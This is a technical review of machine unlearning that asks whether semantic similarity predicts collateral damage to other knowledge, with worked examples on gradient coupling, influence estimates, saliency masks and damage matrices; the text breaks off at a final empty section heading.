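# Does semantic similarity predict collateral damage in machine unlearning?

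## Unlearning, retain sets and the assumption that damage stays near the target

Machine unlearning means removing particular data, facts or abilities from a trained model while changing everything else it can do as little as possible. The reasons for doing this are mostly legal or protective. A person may ask a company to delete personal information that a language model has memorised, a rights holder may object to copyrighted text, and some knowledge is dangerous. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as the model that would have come from training on everything except the unwanted data. Retraining a large model costs too much, and outside auditors often cannot see the training data. Practical methods therefore mostly change the existing model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

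The same parameters take part in many behaviours, so a change that removes one concept often harms others. This unintended loss is called collateral damage, though some papers use "interference" or "over-forgetting". Preventing it requires guessing which concepts will be harmed, and the usual guess is those close in meaning to the target. On this assumption, removing facts about one footballer makes the model worse on other footballers but leaves its knowledge of chemistry intact.

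### The unlearning objective

Most methods continue training the model on two collections of data. The forget set holds the data or prompts that express what the model is to lose. The retain set holds data that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, give the general form that most such methods share:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\bigl[-L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)\bigr]$$

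Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $L_f(\theta)$ is the average loss on the forget set, and $L_r(\theta)$ is the average loss on the retain set. Each loss grows as the model gives the recorded answers less probability. Because $L_f$ has a minus sign, minimising the expression pushes the forget loss up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts.

With $\lambda=0$ only the forget term remains, and the method is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which has no upper limit, so the objective has no built-in stopping point. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing one famous person at a time and averaging over five people. The retain quality score, which covers questions about related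 people and general instructions, fell from 51.2 before unlearning to 0.0 after gradient ascent alone. With retain data added, it was 45.7. The zero is partly due to the scoring, because a harmonic mean is near zero whenever any component is. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing gives 25%, also fell, from 68.1% to 33.9% with gradient ascent alone and to 60.7% with retain data.

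Unlearning still needs a retain set even when the forget term is gentler. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a bounded alternative to gradient ascent that slows the collapse, but when Choi and colleagues applied it using only the forget set, it too ended with a retain quality of 0.0.

The retain term itself comes in several versions. The simplest is the ordinary training loss on retain examples; gradient ascent plus this term goes by the name of gradient difference. Another is the KL penalty, which ignores the recorded answers and penalises any departure from the original model's predictions. At each position in a retain text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If $P$ is the original model's distribution and $Q$ the current one's, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

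$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, average it over positions and retain examples and add it to the negated forget loss.

Representation-level methods act on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The best known is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations that forget texts produce towards a fixed random vector. A second term penalises the squared distance between the current and original activations on retain texts. The forget term has no minus sign this time because the activations have a fixed target, but the two terms play the same roles as before.

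The retain set could contain everything the model was trained on except the forget set, but in practice it is a sample, often a small one. In their benchmark, Maini and colleagues pair each forget example with one randomly drawn retain example to limit computation. Bushipaka and colleagues calculate that in the largest version of this benchmark, five passes over 400 forget examples use at most 2,000 of the 3,600 available retain examples. Someone has to choose what goes in the retain set, usually by closeness in meaning.

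### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To put a number on closeness in meaning, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network assigns to a word, a sentence or an image. Training tends to give related items vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement in direction between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

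The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The value ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

In an invented example with three-entry embeddings, "beagle" is (3, 4, 0), "foxhound" is (4, 3, 0) and "velodrome" is (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5, because the squares of its entries sum to 25. The dot product of beagle and foxhound is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. For beagle and velodrome, the dot product is 0 + 12 + 0 = 12 and the similarity is 0.48. Doubling every entry of a vector would not change these similarities, because they depend only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

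The choice of network matters more than the similarity formula. A separate text encoder measures similarity independently of the model that will undergo unlearning, and roughly approximates human judgement. Other papers take the vectors from inside a model. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), which deals with images, applies the cosine to learned intermediate features. If this internal similarity predicts damage, it shows something about how the model organises its knowledge, but a person looking at a list of concepts might not have been able to make the same prediction.

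### Human-defined neighbourhoods

Researchers build many retain sets without embeddings. They pick concepts already grouped together by people or a reference work, and treat the group as the target's neighbourhood.

The benchmark of Choi and colleagues has 20 targets, taken from the most popular pages on Wikipedia, and ten neighbours for each. A neighbour's page must be about a person, link to and from the target's page, and rank in the top ten by page views over the past three years. Some people are neighbours of more than one target, so the 200 places cover 144 people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned the pages into question-and-answer pairs, 15,651 about the targets and 90,954 about the neighbours. Choi and colleagues built the benchmark this way because of what they present as a hunch, that general text would not teach a model to separate a person from closely related people.

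TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictitious, the models can only have learned about them from this training. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the remaining fictitious authors form the retain set. Two further sets, on real authors and general world facts, are more distant from the forgotten material. The benchmark is still in use, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) relies on the same division.

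These two designs embody different ideas of what a neighbour is. Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish direct neighbours, which have a factual connection to the target, from indirect neighbours, which merely resemble it. Their example is Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian born in Florence. Florence is a direct neighbour. Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni, as fellow Italian humanists, are indirect ones, and TOFU's other authors are neighbours only in this looser sense. (The paper also lists syntactic neighbours, questions that share a form whatever their subject.)

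Each definition leaves things out. Bushipaka and colleagues object to requiring mutual links because Varchi's page links to Florence but Florence's page does not link back. The rule therefore excludes Florence, even though forgetting Varchi could well affect what the model knows about it. The people-only condition would exclude Florence anyway. Bushipaka and colleagues also chose their own indirect neighbours without examining the model's internals, by asking a language model for names in the same field as each target. They concede that profession is a substitute, since real indirect connections are hard to find without looking at the model's activations and training data.

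### The assumption and its three parts

All these choices assume that unlearning does the most damage to the concepts nearest in meaning to the target. Bushipaka and colleagues say that researchers construct neighbour sets on this basis. Maini and colleagues began from the premise that "weight spaces are often entangled with neighboring concepts" and concluded that semantically close data would probably make a good retain set. The assumption also shapes new methods, such as the one in *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which draws retain examples more often the closer they are to the forget set.

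Semantic similarity could plausibly predict collateral damage. If related concepts produce similar activations, a parameter change that alters the model's response to one should alter its response to the other. The size of this effect is the coupling between the two concepts, which researchers can estimate more directly from inner products of gradients than from similarity. But coupling depends on the model's parameters and may not match similarity in meaning. A model could store two related facts separately, or use the same parameters for two things that no person would connect.

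The assumption also combines three questions that need different evidence: whether damage falls with distance from the target on average, whether similarity predicts which individual concepts are damaged, and whether protecting similar concepts protects the rest.

TOFU provides an early and widely used result on the average trend. Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B, with 5% of the data as the forget set, and tracked ROUGE, which measures how much wording the model's answers share with the correct ones. Scores on the other fictitious authors dropped sharply, even though the retain term uses data about those same authors. Scores on real authors dropped less, and scores on world facts hardly changed. This order fits the assumption, but three groups make a coarse scale, and they differ in more than meaning. The model learned about the fictitious authors in the same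 short round of training as the forget set, from questions in the same style, whereas it already knew the world facts. Either difference could produce the same order.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as damage. Most studies compare the model before and after unlearning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, instead compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, because removing the data would cause some losses near the target under any method. Several unlearning methods still produced models that differed systematically from the retrained one on examples close to the forget set, so at least part of the nearby harm comes from the methods.

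Predicting which individual concepts will be damaged is a harder test of similarity than predicting average damage. Suppose a model knows 100 concepts besides the target. Ten are close to it and lose 6 points each. Of the 90 distant concepts, 87 lose nothing and three lose 30 points each. Average damage falls with distance, from 6 points in the close group to 1 in the distant group, but the three worst-hit concepts are all distant. A retain set built from the ten neighbours would miss them. If the same three concepts were damaged whatever the target, they would be hubs, and their similarity to any one target would be irrelevant.

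Some evidence does support similarity as a predictor at this finer level. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports that retain examples closer to the forget set in representation space lost more ROUGE. In one run in *I-CARE* (2026), an image generator was made to forget the giant schnauzer, and the four most damaged breeds were the four most similar to it. Neither result settles how often the worst damage falls outside the most similar items, because the first is a trend across examples and the second is a single run.

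The most important practical question is whether training on a target's neighbours also protects other concepts, and it is easy to mistake better scores on the neighbours themselves for an answer. Choi and colleagues compared models whose retain data contained only general instructions with models whose retain data also included the neighbours. Forget quality and general benchmark scores were about the same, but retain quality was much worse without the neighbours. Because retain quality includes held-out questions from the neighbour set, the comparison shows that training on a group of people helps the model retain knowledge of that group. This is useful but not very surprising, and it provides little evidence about concepts that are neither targets nor neighbours. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) has a similar limit. Replacing neighbour data with generic Wikipedia text lowered the score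 from 0.58 to 0.56 with one retain loss and from 0.62 to 0.60 with the other, but that score again measures performance on the neighbours.

*The WMDP Benchmark* took the opposite approach and used general Wikipedia articles as its retain set. Its researchers had also collected biology and computer security texts close to what they wanted to remove, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain text was different in content, because similar text retaught the model the hazardous material. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell steeply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to the targets. Some of that loss may be hard to avoid, since introductory and dangerous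 virology share a good deal of content, but the paper counts it as over-removal and recommends that later methods try the subject-specific retain sets it did not use.

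## How coupling between concepts in the parameters is measured

To test whether semantic similarity predicts collateral damage, researchers can compare it with the damage measured after unlearning or with the coupling between two concepts, estimated from the model's parameters. Estimating the coupling takes less compute, but every estimate relies on simplifications that can cause it to miss real damage.

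### The first-order estimate

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$. Its gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of gradient ascent on example $i$, with step size $\eta$, changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta=\eta\,g_i$. If the step is small, the loss on another example $j$ changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

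$$L_j(\theta+\Delta\theta)-L_j(\theta)\;\approx\;g_j\cdot\Delta\theta\;=\;\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

The estimate is first-order because it drops all terms of order $\eta^2$ and higher. If the gradient inner product $g_i\cdot g_j$ is positive, forgetting $i$ also harms $j$. If it is zero, $j$ does not change, and if it is negative, $j$ improves. Ordinary training descends the gradient instead of ascending it, so the signs are reversed.

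For a linear layer, the inner product splits into two factors. Such a layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $z=Wx$. The error signal $\delta=\partial L/\partial z$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of that output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is $\delta_a x_b$. Multiplying these entries for two examples and adding them up gives

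$$\sum_{a,b}\delta_{i,a}\,x_{i,b}\,\delta_{j,a}\,x_{j,b}=(x_i\cdot x_j)(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j).$$

Two examples are therefore coupled through a layer only if both their inputs and their error signals overlap. The total coupling for a network is the sum over its layers. In a language model, each layer processes every token, so every pair of tokens, one from each text, contributes a product of input overlap and error-signal overlap.

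Similarity measures capture at most the first factor, because the error signal depends on the answer in the training data and on how far the model is from giving it. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/3 to each of three possible answers. The error signal at the output is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the training answer. If that answer is the first option, the signal is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The product $\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$ is then 2/3 for two questions with the same answer and −1/3 for two with different answers. Forgetting one answer shifts probability to the others, which can improve the model on a similar question with a different answer.

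### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer's input has three coordinates, which measure the strength of a particular question template, geography and music. Example A is a geography question in the template, B is a music question in the same template, and C is a geography question in another form. The goal is to make the model forget A. All three examples have the same error signal, of length 1, and $\eta=0.01$.

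| Example | Input | Dot product with A | Rise in loss after one step on A | Cosine with A, topics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0) | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | (3, 0, 1) | 9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last column comes from an embedding that records only the topic, so it drops the first coordinate, which the layer uses. By that measure B is unrelated to A, yet B's loss rises almost as much as the target's and 4.5 times as much as C's. A retain set of geography questions would include C and miss B. The error comes from the missing coordinate, not the cosine formula, which ranks B and C correctly when it includes all three coordinates (0.90 for B and 0.32 for C).

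If only the error signals change, so that A has (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), their dot product is zero. The estimated damage to B is then 9 × 0 × 0.01 = 0, even though the inputs overlap as much as before. If B's signal were (−1, 0) instead, its loss would fall by 0.09.

### What the first-order estimate leaves out

In *Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this estimate to derive a rule for protecting retain data. They prove that an update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to the gradients of all those losses. Their method removes the component of the forgetting update that lies in the span of the retain gradients and applies only the remainder, which is orthogonal to them.

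In the worked example, protecting B while forgetting A shifts damage to C, which is unprotected. With identical unit error signals, the gradients have the same dot products as the inputs. Protecting B means subtracting 0.9 × B from A, which leaves (0.3, 1, −0.9). Its dot product with B is zero, as intended, but its dot product with A is only 1.9, so a step raises A's loss by 0.019 instead of 0.10. C's loss still rises by 0.02. To forget A as thoroughly as before, the step must be about 5.3 times larger, which raises C's loss by about 0.105.

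Orthogonality to the retain gradients also holds only at the current parameters, because the gradients change as the parameters do. Zhou and colleagues show that an orthogonal step can still raise the retain loss by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. Their method recalculates the retain gradients during unlearning, but it uses a small batch of retain data.

A proof in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* gives a case where the first-order effect averages out and damage remains. It concerns linear regression with squared loss, where gradient ascent removes a single data point with input $x_f$. Each step multiplies the model's error on that point by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, so the error grows faster and faster. After $T$ steps, the error on a retained point $x_q$ has shifted by

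$$\frac{x_q\cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\Bigl[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1\Bigr]$$

times the initial error on the deleted point. Whether the shift helps or hurts depends on the signs of the two initial errors. Averaged over the noise in the data, these effects nearly cancel, and the loss in excess of a retrained model's is proportional to $(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$.

Squaring widens the differences between examples. When A is the deleted input, ten steps at $\eta=0.01$ increase its error about 6.2-fold. The errors on B and C shift by about 4.7 and 1.0 times A's initial error. The expected damage to B is then about 20 times the damage to C, compared with 4.5 times in the one-step estimate.

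### Gradient similarity in knowledge editing

Dividing the gradient inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine similarity. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure GradSim and uses it to study knowledge editing, which aims to replace a fact rather than remove it. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for instance, the model should also infer that he speaks Arabic. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, edited with two methods, GradSim between the original fact and a related one correlated with how well the edit carried over to the related fact. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, reached 0.85.

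The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim has little relation to the outcome within each cluster. A more serious problem for predicting collateral damage is that Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the correct answer's likelihood on facts that the edit should have left alone. They take this to confirm that GradSim matters where knowledge is supposed to change. But coupling in the parameters does not depend on whether anyone wants the change, so a good measure of it should work for both kinds of fact.

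GradSim's division by gradient length may be part of the reason. At a given cosine, the first-order damage to a fact is ten times larger if its gradient is ten times longer, but GradSim doesn't capture that difference. The editing methods also target selected parameters, so their updates don't necessarily resemble gradient ascent.

Still, the paper has a clear example of two statements that mean the same thing without being coupled. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, GradSim between a fact in one language and its translation was mostly near zero, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other. By contrast, "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" had very similar gradients despite their opposite meanings, and after an edit the models completed both with "Syria". This is weaker evidence against semantic similarity as a predictor, because many text embeddings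 also place a sentence close to its negation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational.

### Curvature weighting and random perturbation

Plain gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter separately. If the matrix $H$ describes the rescaling, the update is $\eta H^{-1}g_i$ and the estimated rise in the loss on $j$ becomes

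$$\eta\;g_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

Two gradients that are orthogonal under plain ascent can therefore be coupled under another optimiser, so Zhou and colleagues define orthogonality relative to $H$.

Curvature weighting uses the same formula but sets $H$ to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without the factor $\eta$, this is the classical influence function with its sign reversed. It estimates how much the loss on $j$ would rise if example $i$ had slightly less weight in training and the model settled at the new minimum, so it approximates retraining rather than ascent. For modern networks, the Hessian is far too large to compute in full and usually has no inverse.

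A common substitute is the diagonal Fisher information, which for each parameter is the average squared gradient over a set of examples. It ignores interactions between parameters but takes little compute. Dividing by it reduces the influence of parameters that many examples use, which can reverse the ranking of which examples are most vulnerable. Suppose in the worked example that the weights that process the template have a Fisher value of 9, because most questions use a template, and the other weights have a value of 1. The weighted product of A and B is then 3 × 3/9 = 1, and that of A and C is 1 × 2/1 = 2, so C now ranks as more vulnerable than B. Each ranking is correct for its own type of update, so a coupling estimate has to match the update that the unlearning method makes.

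Random perturbation offers a way to estimate coupling without inverting anything. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from a trained model and repeatedly take noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the original weights. This produces many slightly different models that all still perform well. They record the loss on every example for each of these models, and the loss kernel is the covariance of the losses:

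$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_w\bigl[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ stands for the perturbed weights and $\ell(z;w)$ for the loss on example $z$. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, the examples are sensitive to the same changes in the weights. For small perturbations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the kernel is approximately $g_z^{\top}\Sigma\,g_{z'}$. Independent noise of equal size on every weight gives the plain gradient inner product times a constant, and noise that avoids high-loss directions gives an inner product weighted by curvature.

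Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances were much larger within a task than between tasks, where they were close to zero. They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, and compared the result with WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For each of 10,000 images, they took the 30 others whose losses correlated most strongly with it, leaving out images with the same label. These neighbours shared a WordNet category with the original image more often than expected by chance, particularly at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

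This is evidence that coupling follows human categories on average, at least in one image classifier. It is much weaker evidence about individual pairs, because many of the most strongly correlated images shared a texture, shape, colour or layout rather than a category. The result also depends on how close the sampling keeps the weights to their trained values. When the weights could move further away, an image's neighbours tended to share its colour, and when they were kept closer, the neighbours tended to share its place in WordNet. No unlearning run shows which setting is right, and choosing one because it agrees with WordNet would assume what the researchers want to test.

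At some settings, noise in the final layer made the losses of images with the same label all move together, so strongly that ten sampling steps on an untrained model were enough to recover the labels. Adam and colleagues therefore excluded same-label pairs when they looked for neighbours. They also stress that the kernel shows correlation and offer it as a source of hypotheses.

### Overlap of salient weights

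A simpler way to measure coupling is to find the weights that matter most for each concept and count how many two concepts share. SalUn, a widely used unlearning method, updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, a selection called a saliency mask. If masks picked out the weights specific to a concept, the overlap between two masks would be a convenient measure of coupling.

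*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between weight masks in ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images. Each mask selected half the weights. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks of this size share about a quarter of all weights and together cover about three quarters, so their expected Jaccard index is about 1/3.

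On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes had a mean overlap of 0.397, and a class's mask overlapped about as much (0.395) with one computed from the retain set. On a scale where chance is 0 and identical masks are 1, the overlap between different classes is about 0.10, a little above chance. CIFAR-100 gave nearly the same figures. The masks therefore show little sign of isolating weights that belong to one class, although these figures are averages and some pairs of classes may overlap more than others.

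Choosing weights by Fisher information selects largely the same weights as SalUn, with mask overlaps of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of gradients in the later layers. On CIFAR-10, those layers accounted for about 92% of the forget gradient's squared norm and about 95% of the retain gradient's, so any method that ranks weights by gradient size will tend to choose from the same layers.

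The choice of weights also made little difference to the forgetting. The classifier stopped predicting the forgotten class with SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask. In each case, a simple test on the model's internal features still recovered the class about 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.5% for a model retrained without that class. Even when the researchers froze the last block of layers and the classifier head, where gradient-based masks select most of their weights, changing the remaining weights cut accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0% and 4%.

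Mask overlap also ignores signs, which is a more basic weakness. The gradients (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 0, 0) have identical masks but an inner product of zero. If the second gradient were (−2, −2, 0, 0), the masks would still match, but forgetting one example would improve the other. Habbati and colleagues also note that their results cover class removal in one small architecture, and that language models and diffusion models (image generators that remove noise step by step) may behave differently.

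### The damage matrix and hubs

The most direct method is to run unlearning many times and measure the damage to every other concept after each run. The results form a damage matrix, in which the entry $z_{ij}$ is the damage to concept $j$ after run $i$. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) builds such matrices for ordinary fine-tuning, with one row per new task and one column per earlier training example. Its main measure of damage is the increase in log perplexity, which is the average loss per token. Each run starts from the same original model, so the runs do not affect each other.

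A damage matrix doesn't rely on the assumption that steps are small, and it can reveal where estimates that need less compute fail. In a language model with a billion parameters, Jin and Ren found that gradient inner products had a correlation of only 0.06 with measured forgetting. But the matrix takes a lot of compute to produce, and it describes one training method at one setting. It also covers only the concepts that researchers chose to evaluate. Jin and Ren were limited to a single run per task, so each entry includes chance variation between runs.

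Some matrices have a very simple structure. A matrix has rank one if a single number for each row and a single number for each column are enough to reproduce it:

$$z_{ij}=\alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures how damaging run $i$ is, and $\beta_j$ measures how vulnerable concept $j$ is to damage. In an invented example, one run removes "accordion" and has $\alpha=1$, and another removes "glacier" and has $\alpha=3$. The evaluated concepts are "lighthouse", "teapot" and "heron", with $\beta$ equal to 6, 2 and 1 respectively.

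| Concept removed | Lighthouse | Teapot | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordion | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Glacier | 18 | 6 | 3 |

Lighthouse is a receiving hub because it takes two thirds of the damage in both runs. Glacier is an emitting hub because removing it does three times as much damage to each concept as removing the other target. The damaged concepts rank in the same order in both rows, so the column values are enough to rank them, whichever concept was the target. If a real matrix had exactly this form, similarity to the target could not improve the prediction.

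A rank-one matrix does not necessarily contain a hub. If every $\beta_j$ were equal, the matrix would still have rank one, but all concepts would be damaged equally. A matrix can also contain hubs alongside damage that depends on the particular pair of concepts. Jin and Ren's matrices are mixed in this way, since a rank-one approximation accounted for more than half of the variation in their OLMo language models but left much unexplained.

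Under the first-order estimate, hubs could arise if every gradient were mostly a multiple of one common direction, as would happen if most questions relied on the same template weights. Then $g_i\approx a_i u$ for some vector $u$, and the inner products $g_i\cdot g_j\approx a_i a_j\|u\|^2$ form a rank-one matrix. The same number $a_i$ determines how much damage a concept causes and how much it receives, so emitting and receiving hubs should be the same concepts. If they differ in a measured matrix, the difference must have another cause, such as runs of different lengths or effects beyond first order.

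### Row and column effects in correlations

A pooled correlation, computed between damage and similarity over all cells of the damage matrix, can miss a real effect of similarity. Some runs do more damage than others, and some concepts are more easily damaged, and either difference can obscure the effect of the particular pair.

In another invented example, each of two runs has one concept with a similarity of 0.8 to the target, and all the others have a similarity of 0.2. The higher similarity adds exactly 6 points of damage. The second run is harsher and adds 10 points to every concept. The third concept is fragile and takes 30 extra points of damage in both runs.

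| | Concept P | Concept Q | Concept R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: damage (similarity) | 6 (0.8) | 0 (0.2) | 30 (0.2) |
| Run 2: damage (similarity) | 10 (0.2) | 16 (0.8) | 40 (0.2) |

The pooled correlation between similarity and damage is −0.31, although similarity always increases damage. Computing the correlation within each run removes the difference in harshness but still gives −0.33, because R dominates both rows.

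Subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each damage value, then adding the overall mean, removes both effects. For P in run 1, this gives 6 − 12 − 8 + 17 = 3. The same calculation gives −3 for Q and 0 for R in run 1, and −3, 3 and 0 in run 2. The adjusted similarities are 0.3, −0.3 and 0 in run 1 and −0.3, 0.3 and 0 in run 2, so their correlation with the adjusted damage values is exactly 1.

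Subtracting means works when run and concept effects add. If they multiply, as in the rank-one model, subtraction leaves a pattern that can look like pairwise coupling. In the lighthouse example, it leaves −3, 1 and 2 in the first row, even though the matrix contains no pairwise effect. Taking logarithms first solves this by turning products into sums, but requires every damage value to be positive. Otherwise, researchers can fit $\alpha_i\beta_j$ and examine the residuals.

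Row and column effects can also create a misleading positive correlation. If the most fragile concepts have embeddings close to those of all the other concepts, similarity will appear to predict damage even when the choice of target has no effect on the damage.

The correlation to use depends on the purpose. The adjusted one shows whether similarity has an effect of its own. A person choosing a retain set also needs to know which concepts will be damaged most, and in the example above that is R in both runs. Similarity has a real effect there, but choosing concepts by similarity would protect P or Q while R loses several times as much.

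### Choosing the baseline

Each entry in a damage matrix is a difference from a reference model, which is either the original model or one retrained without the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* uses a retrained model.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about which concept was damaged more. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on both a concept close to the target and a distant one. After unlearning, it scores 80% on the close concept and 82% on the distant one. A retrained model scores 82% and 90%. Compared with the original model, the close concept shows more damage (10 points versus 8), but compared with the retrained model, the distant concept does (8 points versus 2).

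| | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Loss from original | Loss from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close concept | 90% | 82% | 80% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Distant concept | 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 8 points |

The close concept degrades more than the distant one relative to the original model. But most of that loss also appears in the retrained model, so it was unavoidable, and the unlearning method did more unnecessary damage to the distant concept.

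The retrained model is therefore the right baseline for claims about what an unlearning method does wrong. It also provides the target accuracy on the forget set, which need not be zero. In an experiment in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, the researchers deleted half of the training images of couches. The retrained model still classified 47.4% of the deleted images correctly, because it had learned about couches from the other half. A method that reduced this figure to zero would be further from retraining.

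The original model is the better baseline for claims about what users will lose. If unlearning damages the model's knowledge of introductory virology, someone who relied on that knowledge is worse off, whether or not retraining would have had the same effect.

A damage matrix would also require a separate retrained model for every row, which is impractical for most large language models. Retraining takes less computation on benchmarks built on invented facts, because researchers need to repeat only the short round of training that taught the model those facts. Even then, results vary between retrained models. Over five repetitions of the couch experiment, the 47.4% figure had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a difference of a point or two from a single retrained model could be chance. For a broad ability, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, it may also be unclear which training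 data to leave out.

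## Fine-tuning language models: forgetting that similarity does not explain

Jin and Ren fine-tuned language models on new tasks, such as summarising news or correcting punctuation, and recorded in damage matrices what the models forgot from their earlier training. This forgetting was unintended, and fine-tuning lowers the loss on its target data, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent raises it. But the damage arises in the same way, because parameter changes made for one purpose alter other behaviour. The matrices support a comparison of similarity with damage across about 12 million pairs.

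### The design

Jin and Ren needed models whose training data is public, so they used four open families, OLMo, OLMo2, MPT and Pythia, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For the two base OLMo models, the rows of the matrix are 85 tasks from three collections of instructions and answers (FLAN, Tulu and Dolly), and the columns are 141,876 passages of 2,048 tokens from Dolma, the text collection used to train OLMo. The matrix for an instruction-tuned version of OLMo covers 142 tasks and 10,718 earlier training examples. The matrices for the other families cover 19 tasks each.

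Most runs updated all the parameters for 1,000 steps, with eight examples per step. Damage is the rise in log perplexity on a passage. For some of the instruction-tuned model's examples, Jin and Ren also recorded whether a correct answer became wrong.

Chance variation between runs seems to have had little effect. When Jin and Ren repeated eight tasks on OLMo-7B with a different random seed, the damage correlated at 0.94 with the damage in the original runs.

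### Four measures, no useful correlation

Jin and Ren compared the damage to OLMo-1B with two similarity measures and two parameter-based estimates. Text overlap is the cosine between word-frequency vectors that give rare words more weight. Representation similarity uses OLMo-1B's own final layer. The Spearman correlation compares ranks rather than values.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
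| Text overlap | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Representation similarity | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Weight change times gradient | −0.003 | −0.009 |

Even the largest of these accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in damage. Passages that shared more words with a task were damaged very slightly less than others.

The gradient measures failed as well as the similarity measures, so the table gives no evidence about which passages and tasks share parameters. If the gradient measures had succeeded where similarity failed, the obvious conclusion would be that the model uses the same parameters for things that people consider unrelated. The table shows only that none of the four measures, as computed here, predicts which passages the model will do worse on.

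The correlations also pool all cells of the matrix, which can hide an effect confined to a few close pairs. If one pair in 1,000 were closely related, and damage in those pairs were two standard deviations above the rest, the correlation between closeness and damage would be only about 0.06. Most pairs in this matrix are probably distant, since a punctuation task has no obvious connection to a random web page. Unlearning usually involves a much narrower comparison, between a concept and its near neighbours. The table is therefore strong evidence that similarity does not generally rank what a model will forget, but weak evidence about what happens very close to a target.

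### Why the first-order estimates might have failed

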